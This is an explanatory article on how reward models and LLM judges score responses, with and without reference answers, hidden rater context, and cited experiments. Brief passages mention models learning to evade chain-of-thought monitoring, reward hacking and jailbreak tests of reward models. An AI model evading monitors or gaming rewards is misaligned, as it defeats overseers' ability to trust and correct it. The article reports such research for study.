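# What a reward model sees when it scores a response, and how that limits it as a general judge of quality

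## What goes into a reward model and what comes out

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores a language model's responses. It takes a prompt, such as a question or an instruction, and a response, and returns a number that should be higher for better responses. In the most common design, which Lambert (2026) describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers start from an existing language model and add a small layer that turns its internal representation of the text into a single number. The training data usually come from people who read two responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer, and the reward model learns to predict those choices. The wider term *judge* covers any model that assesses responses, including an ordinary language model instructed to grade them.

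Reward models have three main uses. In training, a language model writes a response, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The model being trained is called the *policy*. In best-of-N selection, the language model stays unchanged. It writes N responses to a prompt, say sixteen, and the system keeps the one with the highest score. In evaluation, the scores are used to measure the model that wrote the responses, called the *producing model*. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's researchers used reward-model scores to choose between versions of their fine-tuned models when developing InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. They also used the scores to choose a text to put in front of GPT-3's prompts, after two of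 them had each spent an hour looking for a good one. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, argues that reward models do the same job as the automatic metrics used in translation and summarization research, although the two literatures rarely cite each other.

### The possible inputs

A judge that scores a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ doesn't have to receive any particular input. Four kinds of input are possible, and each makes the judge a different function.

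- $r(x, y)$ takes the prompt and the response. The judge receives the question "Why is the sky blue?" and one explanation, and returns 1.7.
- $r(x, y, y^{*})$ also takes a *reference answer* $y^{*}$, an answer that somebody has accepted as correct or good. The judge receives an arithmetic problem, a solution that ends in 42, and the information that the correct result is 41.
- $r(x, y_1, \dots, y_k)$ takes two or more responses to one prompt. The judge receives a news article with two summaries of it, and returns "the second is better".
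- $r(x, y, \pi)$ also takes information about the producing model $\pi$. The judge receives a short proof and the fact that its author is a small model that fails at most problems of this kind.

Most reward models have the first form, which is *reference-free*. The last form is rare. The most similar model in common use is the value function, an auxiliary model in some reinforcement-learning algorithms. Lambert explains that a value function receives a prompt and an unfinished response and estimates how much reward is still to come. Its training targets come from the policy's samples and change as the policy changes. The same unfinished response can therefore have a different correct value under a different policy, even though the policy is not an explicit input.

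Judges also differ in how many responses they score together. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of the field, separates *pointwise* scoring, in which each response is scored independently, from *pairwise* scoring, in which the judge compares two responses and selects one. *Listwise* scoring extends the comparison to a longer list. A standard reward model learns from pairs, but after training it scores one response at a time, so it is a pointwise judge. Lambert reprints a well-known example of a pairwise judge, the grading prompt of the chat benchmark MT-Bench. The prompt puts two assistants' answers after the user's question and asks a language model for a short explanation, then a verdict of A, B or tie. It also tells the model not to let the order or length of the answers influence it.

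Reward models also differ in what they output. The standard reward model returns one number for the whole response. An outcome reward model estimates, at every token (a word or piece of a word), the probability that the response will end in a correct answer, and a process reward model scores each step of a solution. A generative reward model writes its assessment in words. A more detailed output doesn't mean the model had more information to judge from. A process reward model that scores twelve steps of a calculation still receives only the problem and the calculation.

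### From word overlap to learned preferences

The first judges compared a response with a reference. In the mid-2010s, researchers began to train text-generating systems by reinforcement learning, using as rewards the metrics their field already used to grade output. *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015) used BLEU, which counts the short word sequences that a translation shares with a human one, and ROUGE-2, which measures how many of the reference's two-word sequences appear in the output. It did so because systems were trained to predict one word at a time but tested on the whole text. For the same reason, *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) refined its translation model with GLEU, a relative of BLEU that Google's engineers found better suited to single sentences. Rewards like these measure how much $y$ overlaps with $y^{*}$ and hardly involve the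 prompt. Gehrmann recounts that systems optimized for such metrics learned to produce text that scored well but was not fluent, and that the problem shrank when researchers moved to metrics that compare meanings instead of words.

Meanwhile, researchers working on games and simulated robotics were developing ways to learn a reward from human choices. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of video clips one or two seconds long, asked which they preferred, and fitted a reward function to the answers. This required no model performance as a reference. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. Their reward model took a post and a summary, and the human-written summary that ROUGE would have needed as a reference became another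 candidate for labelers to compare. On pairs of summaries from their supervised models, ROUGE agreed with labelers about 57% of the time. On pairs from the model trained with human feedback, its agreement fell to about 50%, which is chance, while the reward models still reached 62%. Because ROUGE both needs a reference and counts words, this comparison can't separate the effects of the two, and Gehrmann notes that the team did not try existing metrics that compare meaning. In 2022, InstructGPT extended the method to requests of all kinds. Labelers ranked between four and nine responses to a prompt, and the reward model again took only a prompt and a response.

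### How comparisons become scores

A labeler's choice between two responses has to turn into a score for each. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that statisticians also use to rank sports teams from match results. It sets the probability that a person prefers response $y_1$ to response $y_2$ at

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

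Christiano and colleagues compare a reward model's scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

Take two responses to one prompt, with scores of 2 and 1. The gap is 1, and $\sigma(1)$ is about 0.73, so the model predicts that 73 people in 100 would choose the first response. A gap of 2 would give 0.88. Training turns this prediction into a loss, a quantity that the training procedure tries to make small:

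$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big),$$

where $y_w$ is the response that the labeler preferred and $y_l$ the other. If the labeler chose the response with the score of 2, the loss is about 0.31. If the labeler chose the other one, it is about 1.31, and the next training step pushes the two scores towards each other much harder.

The formula extends to longer rankings. Lambert gives a listwise version, the Plackett–Luce model, in which a labeler picks the best response, then the best of those that remain, and so on, with probabilities proportional to $e^{r}$ at each pick. If three responses score 2, 1 and 0, the probability is about 0.67 that the top-scoring one is picked first and about 0.73 that the middle one is then picked over the last, so the whole order has a probability of about 0.49.

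In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) spell out the assumptions about people behind the formula: every response has one fixed true value for its prompt, every annotator perceives that value plus a personal bias, and the differences between these biases follow a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with somewhat heavier tails than the normal distribution. If the differences were normally distributed, the formula would be slightly different and match Thurstone's older model.

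Now add 5 to both scores in the example. They become 7 and 6, the gap is still 1, the predicted probability is still 0.73, and the loss does not move. The same happens with any amount, and the amount may differ from prompt to prompt. Let $f(x)$ be any function of the prompt alone and define a new reward $r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + f(x)$. Then

$$r'(x,y_w) - r'(x,y_l) = r(x,y_w) + f(x) - r(x,y_l) - f(x) = r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l),$$

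and the two reward models fit every comparison equally well. Suppose that a recipe request has two responses with scores of 2 and 1, and a legal question has two with scores of 0 and −1. On these numbers both recipes beat both legal answers. Add 5 to the legal answers and both of them beat both recipes, yet no labeler's choice between two recipes or between two legal answers could tell the two scorings apart. As long as every comparison stays within one prompt, the data never fix how scores on different prompts compare.

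*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which trains language models from preferences without a separate reward model, relies on this freedom. It treats two reward functions as equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt, $f(x)$, a definition that *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (2023) restates. *Direct Preference Optimization* then proves that equivalent reward functions predict the same preferences and lead to the same best policy. The best policy stays the same because $f(x)$ adds the same amount to the reward for every response to prompt $x$. For the same reason, $f(x)$ doesn't change which response best-of-N selection picks, or the difference between two models' average scores on identical prompts. But it can distort the result when someone applies a single cut-off to responses from many prompts, or concludes from the scores that a model is better at recipes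 than at law. These uses raise the question of whether the score can serve as a general measure of quality.

Developers choose a zero point for the scores. Stiennon and colleagues shifted theirs so that the human-written summaries averaged 0, and the InstructGPT team did the same with its labelers' demonstrations. But this shifts every score by the same amount, so the offsets between prompts don't change.

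In practice a reward model does give definite scores to a recipe and to a legal answer. Sun and colleagues help explain where those scores come from by comparing reward modeling with the public arenas in which people vote between the answers of competing language models. Both use the same formula, but an arena scores whole language models. One ranking they cite covered 130 models with more than 1.7 million comparisons, over 26,000 per model on average. A reward model instead scores a single response to a single prompt, and that response typically appears in only one comparison. This is far too little data to estimate each response's score separately, so the network has to infer scores from features of the text, using one set of weights for all prompts. How a recipe's score relates to a legal answer's is therefore a by-product of those shared weights and the training procedure, and the comparisons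 do not test it.

### What a missing input costs

The signatures differ in what they leave out, and a general result from statistics gives the price of an omission. Let $Q$ be the right score of a response and $S$ everything that the judge receives. Suppose the judge learns from examples with known right scores and training minimizes its squared error. For any score $g(S)$ that it might return, the expected error is

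$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Q - g(S))^2 \mid S\big] = \mathrm{Var}(Q \mid S) + \big(\mathbb{E}[Q \mid S] - g(S)\big)^2 .$$

The last term is zero when the judge returns $\mathbb{E}[Q \mid S]$, the average of the right score over everything it cannot see. A larger network or dataset does not reduce the first term, which is the variance of the right score given what the judge does see. A value function, for example, is trained by this kind of regression, so it returns the average reward over all the ways the policy might finish the text.

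Suppose a judge with no record of a town's bridge has to score the answer "1894" to the question "When did the town's bridge open?" The right score is 1 if the year is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and 60% of answers that look like this one are correct. The judge minimizes its expected squared error by giving a score of 0.6, which is wrong for every individual answer and leaves an expected squared error of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If the judge can also see a reference answer, the error falls to zero.

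Reward models that learn from comparisons minimize the Bradley–Terry loss instead of a squared error, so they average preference probabilities instead of scores. Suppose the true gap between two responses is either 3 or −1, with equal chances, depending on a fact the model cannot see. The average gap is 1. The corresponding preference probabilities are 0.95 and 0.27, which average to 0.61, and the gap that produces a probability of 0.61 is only about 0.45. The model therefore scores the two responses closer together than the average of the true gaps.

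With almost every preference dataset, the reward model's input omits who did the labeling. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that InstructGPT's training labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, so the text alone did not determine which response a labeler would choose. Without information about the labeler, a reward model can at best predict what share of labelers would pick each response.

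We can use the same arithmetic to tell when an additional input $Z$ is useful. It can reduce the expected squared error by at most the variance of $\mathbb{E}[Q \mid S, Z]$ given $S$, which measures how much the best guess changes once $Z$ is known. Suppose the judge of the bridge answer also receives a second response to the same question. Half the time the two responses give the same year, and the first answer is then correct in 90% of cases. When the years differ, it is correct in 30%. The average is still 0.6, but the expected squared error drops from 0.24 to 0.15. A reference reduced the error further because it settled whether the answer was correct. An input that leaves the best guess unchanged doesn't reduce the error, whether that input is a reference, a second response or the identity of the model that produced the answer.

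## The view that the prompt and the response are enough

For many tasks, the prompt and the response determine how good the response is. A proof's validity depends only on the statement and the proof, and whether a cover letter meets a requested 200-word limit depends only on the request and the letter. The right score then has zero variance given $(x, y)$, so any error comes from the judge's lack of skill, which more training or a larger model can reduce. A reference answer may still help by saving the judge from solving the problem, but it adds no information that the problem didn't contain.

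The user is in a similar position to the judge. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe gets one recipe and doesn't learn what else the model might have written or how often its recipes fail. If quality means how well the text serves that person, a judge with the same text has what it needs. This argument is weaker when the user can find out more later. People cook the recipe, run the program or look up the date, and then change their minds about the answer, but the judge has to score it before any of this happens.

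Hiding which model wrote a response is also like anonymous marking. Many universities hide students' names from examiners so that a good reputation can't earn extra marks. If a reward model were also given the author's name, and answers from one large model won most of the comparisons in its training data, it could likewise learn to reward that model's name.

Even when the name is hidden, a response's style can reveal which model wrote it. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) points out that older tests often paired a stronger model's response with a weaker model's, so a reward model could pass by recognizing the stronger model's style. *RM-Bench* instead uses one model, GPT-4o, to write both the correct and the incorrect responses to questions in chat, mathematics and code. Each response has a short version, a detailed version and a detailed version with formatting. When the incorrect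 response had the more elaborate style, Skywork-Reward, a leading reward model of the time, chose correctly in only 46.6% of cases, worse than guessing. In one example, another reward model gave 4.48 to a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat, 4.47 to the same sentence with one crucial word wrong, and 4.66 to a longer version of the wrong sentence. Some language-model judges also favor their own outputs even when no name is attached.

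Text-only reward models are also practical. People ask language models for wedding speeches, meal plans and advice about difficult colleagues, and nobody has written reference answers for most of these requests, so a judge that needs a reference can't score the responses. A text-only reward model can, and the same model can also score a Python function. It reads each text once and returns a number without writing anything.

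Developers also withhold some inputs on purpose. In September 2026, OpenAI recommended hiding a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer, from automated graders so that models don't learn to evade monitoring, The Indian Express reported in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that a model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that leaves it out. However, graders had read the reasoning by accident in some of OpenAI's training runs, according to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*.

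### A judge without the answer key

Mathematics is convenient for testing text-only scoring because researchers can withhold the answer key from the judge and use it later to check the scores. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) did this in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, with a judge built on a 27-billion-parameter language model. The judge receives a problem and a solution and returns a probability that the final answer is correct. It answers twice, with the options "correct" and "incorrect" in opposite orders, and averages the two results to reduce any preference for the first option. A two-parameter formula then adjusts the probability. Agnihotri and Kapoor fitted this formula once, using 1,024 solutions that they already knew to be right or wrong, written by four other models. They did not change it afterwards, so the judge needed no answers during training.

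They wanted the scores to be calibrated, so that about 80% of the solutions with a score of 0.8 would be correct, and to stay calibrated as training changed the policy. The policy, a small model called Qwen3-1.7B, wrote eight solutions to each of 32 problems in each of 100 training steps, or 25,600 solutions in total. The calibration error is the average gap between the mean score and the share of correct solutions across ten equal score ranges, with more weight given to ranges that contain more solutions. The first judge's error was 0.074. A comparison judge used the same 27-billion-parameter model and the same adjustments but took its probabilities from the model's ordinary next-word predictions (a *softmax* judge), and its error was 0.141. The first judge's average score also stayed slightly below the policy's true accuracy throughout training, so there was no sign of reward hacking.

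The policy improved as well. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 held-out problems, depended on the reward as follows:

| Reward during training | Accuracy on MATH500 |
|---|---|
| None (no training) | 72.2% |
| Random | 72.8% |
| Softmax judge | 75.5% |
| Calibrated judge | 76.8% |
| Answer key | 76.9% |

Qwen models sometimes improve at mathematics whatever the reward, but here the random reward produced almost no gain, so the other gains probably came from the rewards. The calibrated judge did about as well as the answer key. But its lead over the softmax judge is within the margin of error, so the experiment doesn't show that better calibration produced a better policy. Agnihotri and Kapoor work for FuturixAI, which built the judge. They ran each reward only once, on one small policy. The judge was also far larger than the policy, and they accept that much of the benefit may have come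 from a strong model teaching a weak one.

The judge did worse on problems that the policy mostly failed. In a separate run on 1,758 of these, with a reward that also gave credit for correct steps, the judge gave solutions an average probability of 0.28 of being correct, but only 17% were. Accuracy on MATH500 reached 74.1%, compared with 75.3% with the answer key, though one run isn't enough to establish a gap that small. Agnihotri and Kapoor blame the adjustment formula, which they had fitted on problems of mixed difficulty.

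The judge had a different weakness in programming. Before adjustment, only 74% of the programs it scored above 0.9 were correct. A program's text determines whether it works, but a judge that only reads the text can easily miss an unusual input that makes the program fail.

Their comparisons also give reason to doubt that one scorer can serve every task. An ordinary reward model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 26 million preference pairs, beat the calibrated judge on RM-Bench by 95.1% to 89.1%, although these figures don't separate out the pairs in which style favors the wrong response. The calibrated judge won by 73.5% to 66.8% at judging whether a single answer was correct. Even with a single reading, scoring took 146 of the 340 seconds in each training step. Agnihotri and Kapoor estimate that a judge that writes several critiques of each answer would have to generate ten to a hundred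 times as much text.

### Guessing the prompt from the response

In *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference*, Wang, Brahman and colleagues (2026) use the same two inputs to get more accurate grading from general-purpose models of at most 8 billion parameters, which are often poor at grading when asked directly for a rating. Their method shows the model the response but not the prompt, and asks it to "infer a single instruction that would most plausibly generate the given response." A short program then counts the words that the guess shares with the real prompt, ignoring capitalization, punctuation and articles. The reward is the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the fraction of words in the guess that also appear in the real prompt) and recall (the fraction of words in the real prompt that also appear in the guess).

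Suppose the prompt is "List three causes of the French Revolution" and the response wanders through the whole period. The model might guess "Give an overview of the French Revolution, focusing on its causes", a mismatch that Wang and colleagues use as an illustration. Without the articles, the prompt has six words and the guess has nine, and they share four. Precision is 4/9, recall is 4/6, and the reward is

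$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 4}{6 + 9} \approx 0.53.$$

A response that gives exactly three causes might lead to the guess "List three main causes of the French Revolution", which scores 12/13, or about 0.92.

The team tested 13 small models on RewardBench 2, where a judge must pick the best of four responses and guessing is right 25% of the time. Backward inference averaged 34.5%. The same models averaged 21.0% when they ranked all four responses together, 19.7% when they compared pairs, and 17.3% when they rated each response separately. The scoring rule may explain part of the difference, since ties and badly formatted verdicts counted as errors, and ratings on a ten-point scale can easily tie.

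Most of the improvement came from the part of the benchmark that tests whether responses stay on topic, where backward inference scored 59.6% and the best prompted method scored 27.3%. Backward inference scored between 23% and 28% on factual accuracy, mathematics and precise instructions, which is close to guessing. Among models of 12 to 32 billion parameters, judges that compared pairs did better than backward inference on mathematics (36.1% against 26.3%) and factual accuracy (32.9% against 27.9%).

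Wang and colleagues also used the method as a reward in training. With a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, it raised a 7-billion-parameter policy's average score on five benchmarks from 62.3 to 64.6. Using the same judge's ratings as the reward raised the average to 63.5.

Both methods used the same model, prompt and response, so a text-only judge can perform badly for reasons other than a missing input. But backward inference measures how well a response fits its prompt, which is only part of quality. A model would infer the same question from "The town's bridge opened in 1894" and "The town's bridge opened in 1896", so the true and false answers earn about the same reward. Wang and colleagues also left out safety prompts, for which the right response is a refusal and a response that closely matches the prompt is usually bad.

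### Raters the judge can't see

The main objection to text-only scoring is that people want different things from the same prompt. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a rater's choice but doesn't reach the reward model, such as the rater's income or the criterion they applied. They imagine a chatbot that helps high-school students apply to college. Most of the students who rate its answers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students.

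Suppose 80% of the raters are high-income students who value an answer without the grant at 1 and an answer with it at 0. The other 20% are low-income students who value the answer with the grant at 10 and the one without it at 0. The answer with the grant has a higher average value, 0.2 × 10 = 2, than the answer without it, 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. But if each rater picks the answer they value more, the answer without the grant wins 80% of the comparisons. A reward model fitted to these comparisons scores that answer higher by $\ln(0.8/0.2) \approx 1.39$, and training then teaches the chatbot to leave the grant out.

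Now suppose the low-income students value the answer with the grant at only 1. Its average value falls to 0.2, so the answer without the grant becomes better on average. Yet every rater chooses as before, so the reward model receives the same data. The comparisons record which answer each rater preferred but not by how much. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that for any method that learns only from such choices, there is some population of raters for which its ranking of responses differs from a ranking by average value. But average value isn't automatically the right goal. They warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences can be dangerous.

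They also show that if the comparisons cover all pairs of responses equally often and the reward model is flexible enough, its scores instead rank the responses by *Borda count*, a rule from voting theory. A response's Borda count is the average probability that a random rater prefers it to another response.

Suppose that nurses and patients rate three explanations of how a drug works: a technical one, a plain one and one written as a children's story. Nurses are 60% of the raters and prefer the technical explanation, then the plain one, then the story. Patients prefer the plain one, then the story, then the technical one. The technical explanation beats each of the others 60% of the time, so its average win rate is 0.60. The plain one beats the technical one 40% of the time and the story every time, so its average is 0.70. The story's average is 0.20. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model gives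 scores of about 1.5 for the plain explanation, 1.2 for the technical one and 0 for the story, even though most raters prefer the technical explanation to the plain one. The plain explanation may well be a good compromise, but if the story, which no rater ranked first, were removed from the data, the technical explanation would score highest.

Some hidden context is harmless. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, the reward model still ranks responses by their average value if the effect of hidden context is only random noise that is independent and follows the same distribution for every response. Problems arise when a group of raters consistently needs something that the others don't.

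They found a real example in HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic. Raters chose the more helpful response in half the comparisons and the more harmless one in the other half, but a reward model trained on all of them doesn't learn which criterion applied. The researchers tested reward models on *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, each with one safe and one harmful response. A reward model trained only on the harmlessness data preferred the harmful response in 3.7% of cases, one trained only on the helpfulness data in 52.4%, and one trained on both in 25.1%.

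A text-only judge can at least detect that raters disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that give each response a range of possible scores instead of a single number. When they ranked responses by a score near the bottom of that range, the best of these models preferred the harmful response in only 13.4% of cases. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the standard model trained on the same data. But a wide range of scores doesn't show what the current user needs.

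### Putting the context into the prompt

One reply is that the missing context can be added to the prompt. A prompt can include any text, such as a sentence about the student's family income or a *system prompt* (the standing instructions a developer puts before the user's message). The reward model still has the form $r(x, y)$, but it can now learn that low-income students prefer the answer with the grant and high-income students prefer the one without it. In HH-RLHF, a line naming the criterion would separate the two kinds of comparison. Backward inference can already account for a system prompt. The model receives the response and the user's message and guesses the system prompt, and the response gets a higher reward if the guess is close.

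Adding context to the input works only if someone records that context when collecting the comparisons. A sentence about income is of little use to a reward model that has never learned how income affects people's choices. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that often nobody can observe or record what influenced a rater. For example, two raters may interpret the same labeling instructions differently without noticing. The judge also has to use the added context, and researchers have removed the question to test whether judges use even that.

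Users often leave out the relevant facts too. A student who has never heard of the Pell Grant has no reason to mention family income when asking how to pay for college. The chatbot has to give the same answer to students with different needs, and the developer still has to decide how to weigh the large benefit of mentioning the grant to low-income students against the small inconvenience to everyone else.

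## The view that a judge needs something to check the response against

A second view holds that a judge needs something to check the response against, because a judge that can't answer a question also can't tell a right answer from a plausible one. To decide whether a chatbot has given the right deadline for a Pell Grant application, for example, a judge has to know the deadline, and adding the student's family income to the prompt wouldn't help. The judge could be given a reference answer, a set of relevant facts or a written list of what a good response contains. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) say that developers can trust a judge's verdicts on correctness only if the judge can answer the question itself or receives a correct reference.

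A judge does not always have to know the answer already to check a response. Finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone can check the answer 83 × 97 by multiplying. For many other questions, the judge does need the answer. To check a claim about the median efficiency of a type of solar cell, for example, it has to calculate the median itself or get it from someone who has.

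### What the judge receives and what it costs

A reference answer usually goes into the judge's prompt beside the question and the response, with an instruction to compare the response with the reference. If the answer is a single number, a short program can make the comparison instead. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) found that such a program, comparing results with the answer key for a set of school mathematics problems, was the most precise check it measured.

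The time and money needed to produce a reference depend on who writes it. The finance professionals who worked with Krumdick and colleagues needed about an hour to write and check each question and its answer. For *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) had the language model DeepSeek-V3 write 60,000 references for about $40. But references written by a model can be wrong. The chat benchmark MT-Bench uses GPT-4's answers as references for its 40 mathematics and reasoning questions, and Krumdick and colleagues found a wrong result or invalid reasoning in 15 of them.

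Retrieving facts takes less expert time, because a search system finds relevant passages and nobody has to know the answer in advance. But the judge has to read much more text and still work out the answer from it. In *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026) had their main judge grade answers in batches of 25 without passages, but only 10 with them.

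A *rubric* is a list of criteria, often with a number of points for each. If $c_j$ is 1 when the response meets criterion $j$ and 0 when it doesn't, and $w_j$ is the number of points for that criterion, the score is

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

A rubric for the question "How should I treat a small burn?" might give 5 points for cooling it under running water, 3 for explaining when to see a doctor and 2 for warning against butter. A response that covers only the first two scores 8 out of 10, however it words the advice. Whoever writes the rubric has to know what belongs on it. In health care, experts often write the criteria, according to *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026).

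### Questions the judge can't answer

To test their condition, Krumdick and colleagues needed questions that have clear answers but that language models often get wrong. Their finance professionals wrote 80 two-part conversations, or 160 questions, each with a worked solution. One asks how a telephone lease affects a woman's accounts for 2023. The lease runs for two years from April 2023, and she pays $3,000 upfront and $9,000 at the end of each year. The solution spreads the $21,000 total evenly over the two years, so she records an expense of $7,875 for the nine months to December. A response that recorded only the $3,000 she had paid by then could sound just as competent. The researchers also used the 40 MT-Bench questions, with corrected references.

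Six language models each answered all 200 questions, producing 1,200 responses. Three people graded each response as correct, incorrect or unsure. For the finance questions, the graders were the same professionals. Graders had the reference solution and could look things up, but could not ask a chatbot. A single error made the whole response incorrect. The researchers dropped the 14% of cases in which the graders reached no clear verdict.

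Five of the six models then acted as judges. Each judge graded the responses with no reference, with its own answer as the reference, and with the human-written solution as the reference. The experts had also graded the judges' own answers, so the researchers could separate the questions each judge had answered correctly from those it had got wrong.

They measured agreement with the experts by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

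$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ the rate that chance alone would produce. Suppose a judge and an expert each mark 80% of responses as incorrect. By chance they would agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of them. If they actually agree on 84%, kappa is 0.16/0.32 = 0.5. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. When the judges graded one response at a time, the results were as follows:

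| Judge | Answered correctly: no reference | Own answer | Human reference | Answered wrongly: no reference | Own answer | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Phi-4 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.65 |

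Without a reference, every judge did worse on the questions it had answered incorrectly, and most were close to chance on them. The human reference raised kappa by 0.47 to 0.65 on those questions, compared with 0.12 to 0.23 on the questions the judge had answered correctly. The judges therefore did worse mostly because they didn't know the right answer, though some of the gap could be because hard questions are harder to grade.

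Having a judge write its own answer first did not work as well as giving it a human solution. In a separate test, the judges had to pick the correct response from a pair in which the other was incorrect. On questions that GPT-4o had got wrong, its kappa was 0.30 with no reference, 0.16 with its own answer and 0.83 with the human solution. A judge that relies on its own wrong answer will tend to prefer a response with the same mistake.

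The researchers also tested five leading text-only reward models on the same pairs, along with metrics that compare each response with the human solution by word overlap or similarity of meaning. The weakest language-model judge with a human reference did better than all of them. *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024) had already reported that models given a reference could accurately judge answers to questions they had themselves answered wrongly.

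The human graders saw the same solutions as the judges, so some of the extra agreement may come from using the same reference. Another comparison suggests this isn't the whole explanation. On the questions GPT-4o answered correctly, the researchers gave all five judges its answers, which the experts had confirmed, as references. The average kappa was 0.61, compared with 0.69 with the human solutions and 0.46 with no reference. The researchers conclude that people can check a model's answers instead of writing their own.

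When people edited the references to contain an error, kappa fell to 0.21, far below the result with no reference, because judges marked correct responses as wrong. In a few cases a judge noticed the error and overruled the reference. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) found that scores generally become unreliable when a reference contradicts what the judge learned in training.

### Generous judges

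Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, found that judges tend to accept wrong answers when they don't know the right one. They first tested what each judge model knew about the task it was grading, in experiments covering three languages. Then they varied whether and where the reference answer appeared in the judge's prompt, and counted how many verdicts changed between correct and incorrect. Adding the reference reversed up to 85% of the verdicts in some settings, though typically fewer. On a sample that people had also graded, the changes generally brought the judges closer to the human verdicts. Kranti and Vajjala recommend testing a judge on a sample with reference answers before using it to grade without them.

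Something similar happens with ratings on a scale. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 judges on responses to 5,000 prompts and found that the judges' scores bunched near the top, because most responses look strong on their own.

Krumdick and colleagues used older models, and newer ones can answer more questions. Han and colleagues provide a useful check because they tested Claude Opus 5.5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, on questions that call for data. Their 755 questions included, for example, how many studies of perovskite solar cells reported an efficiency above a certain level, and what the median efficiency was for cells of one type. A program calculated the right answers from 45,441 records of experimental devices. Six systems, all using the same small language model, wrote 4,530 answers, and only 20.4% were correct.

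Opus 5.5 reached a kappa of 0.98 when it had the calculated answer and a rule for how close a response had to be, but only 0.56 when it had just the question and the response. Between the same two conditions, Qwen3-14B fell from 0.67 to 0.09 and Qwen3-8B from 0.62 to 0.11. These two smaller judges were very lenient, reporting accuracies of 48% and 62%. Both ranked the one system that looked nothing up first, although only 4.2% of its answers were correct.

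Opus 5.5 accepted 11.1% of the wrong answers and rejected 30.7% of the right ones. Because there were about four times as many wrong answers as right ones, the two kinds of error nearly canceled out, and its estimate of the answers' overall accuracy, 23.0%, was close to the true figure. A developer who looked only at that estimate would have thought the judge was working well.

### Facts in place of an answer

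Han and colleagues also tried giving the judges the passages each system had retrieved, up to eight per question, instead of the calculated answer. Kappa for Opus 5.5 hardly changed, at 0.58. Eight passages can't establish a median over hundreds of devices, so the judge could rarely tell from them whether the answer was right.

Other evidence was more useful. One of the six systems answered by writing its own queries to the database. When Opus 5.5 saw only the question and the response, it accepted 46.6% of this system's wrong answers. It accepted 26.0% when it could also read the queries and their results, which let it catch mistakes such as a query that calculated an average instead of a median. When it was given the correct answer, it accepted 0.8%.

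If the facts do settle the question, giving them to the judge can provide much of the benefit of a reference answer. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* compared the two on 500 test pairs using balanced accuracy, the average of the share of good items the judge accepts and the share of bad ones it rejects. Guessing gives 0.5. The judge scored 0.645 with neither input, 0.852 with relevant knowledge and 0.919 with a reference answer, so the knowledge provided about three-quarters of the improvement that the reference did. Part of the remaining gap arose because correct responses in this test repeated the reference, and the judge only had to notice the match.

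### References for open-ended requests

Most requests to a chatbot have no single correct answer. Shi and colleagues tested whether references help judges with these requests too. Their five datasets included general instructions, conversations and summaries, and in each dataset people had chosen the better of two responses. GPT-4o wrote a reference for each prompt, and 11 less capable models acted as judges.

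Without references, the judges agreed with the human choices 73.7% of the time. Agreement was 74.0% and 74.8% with two earlier prompts that included the reference but little guidance on how to use it. Shi and colleagues added more explicit instructions to check facts against the reference and compare how closely each response matched it, and agreement rose to 79.1%.

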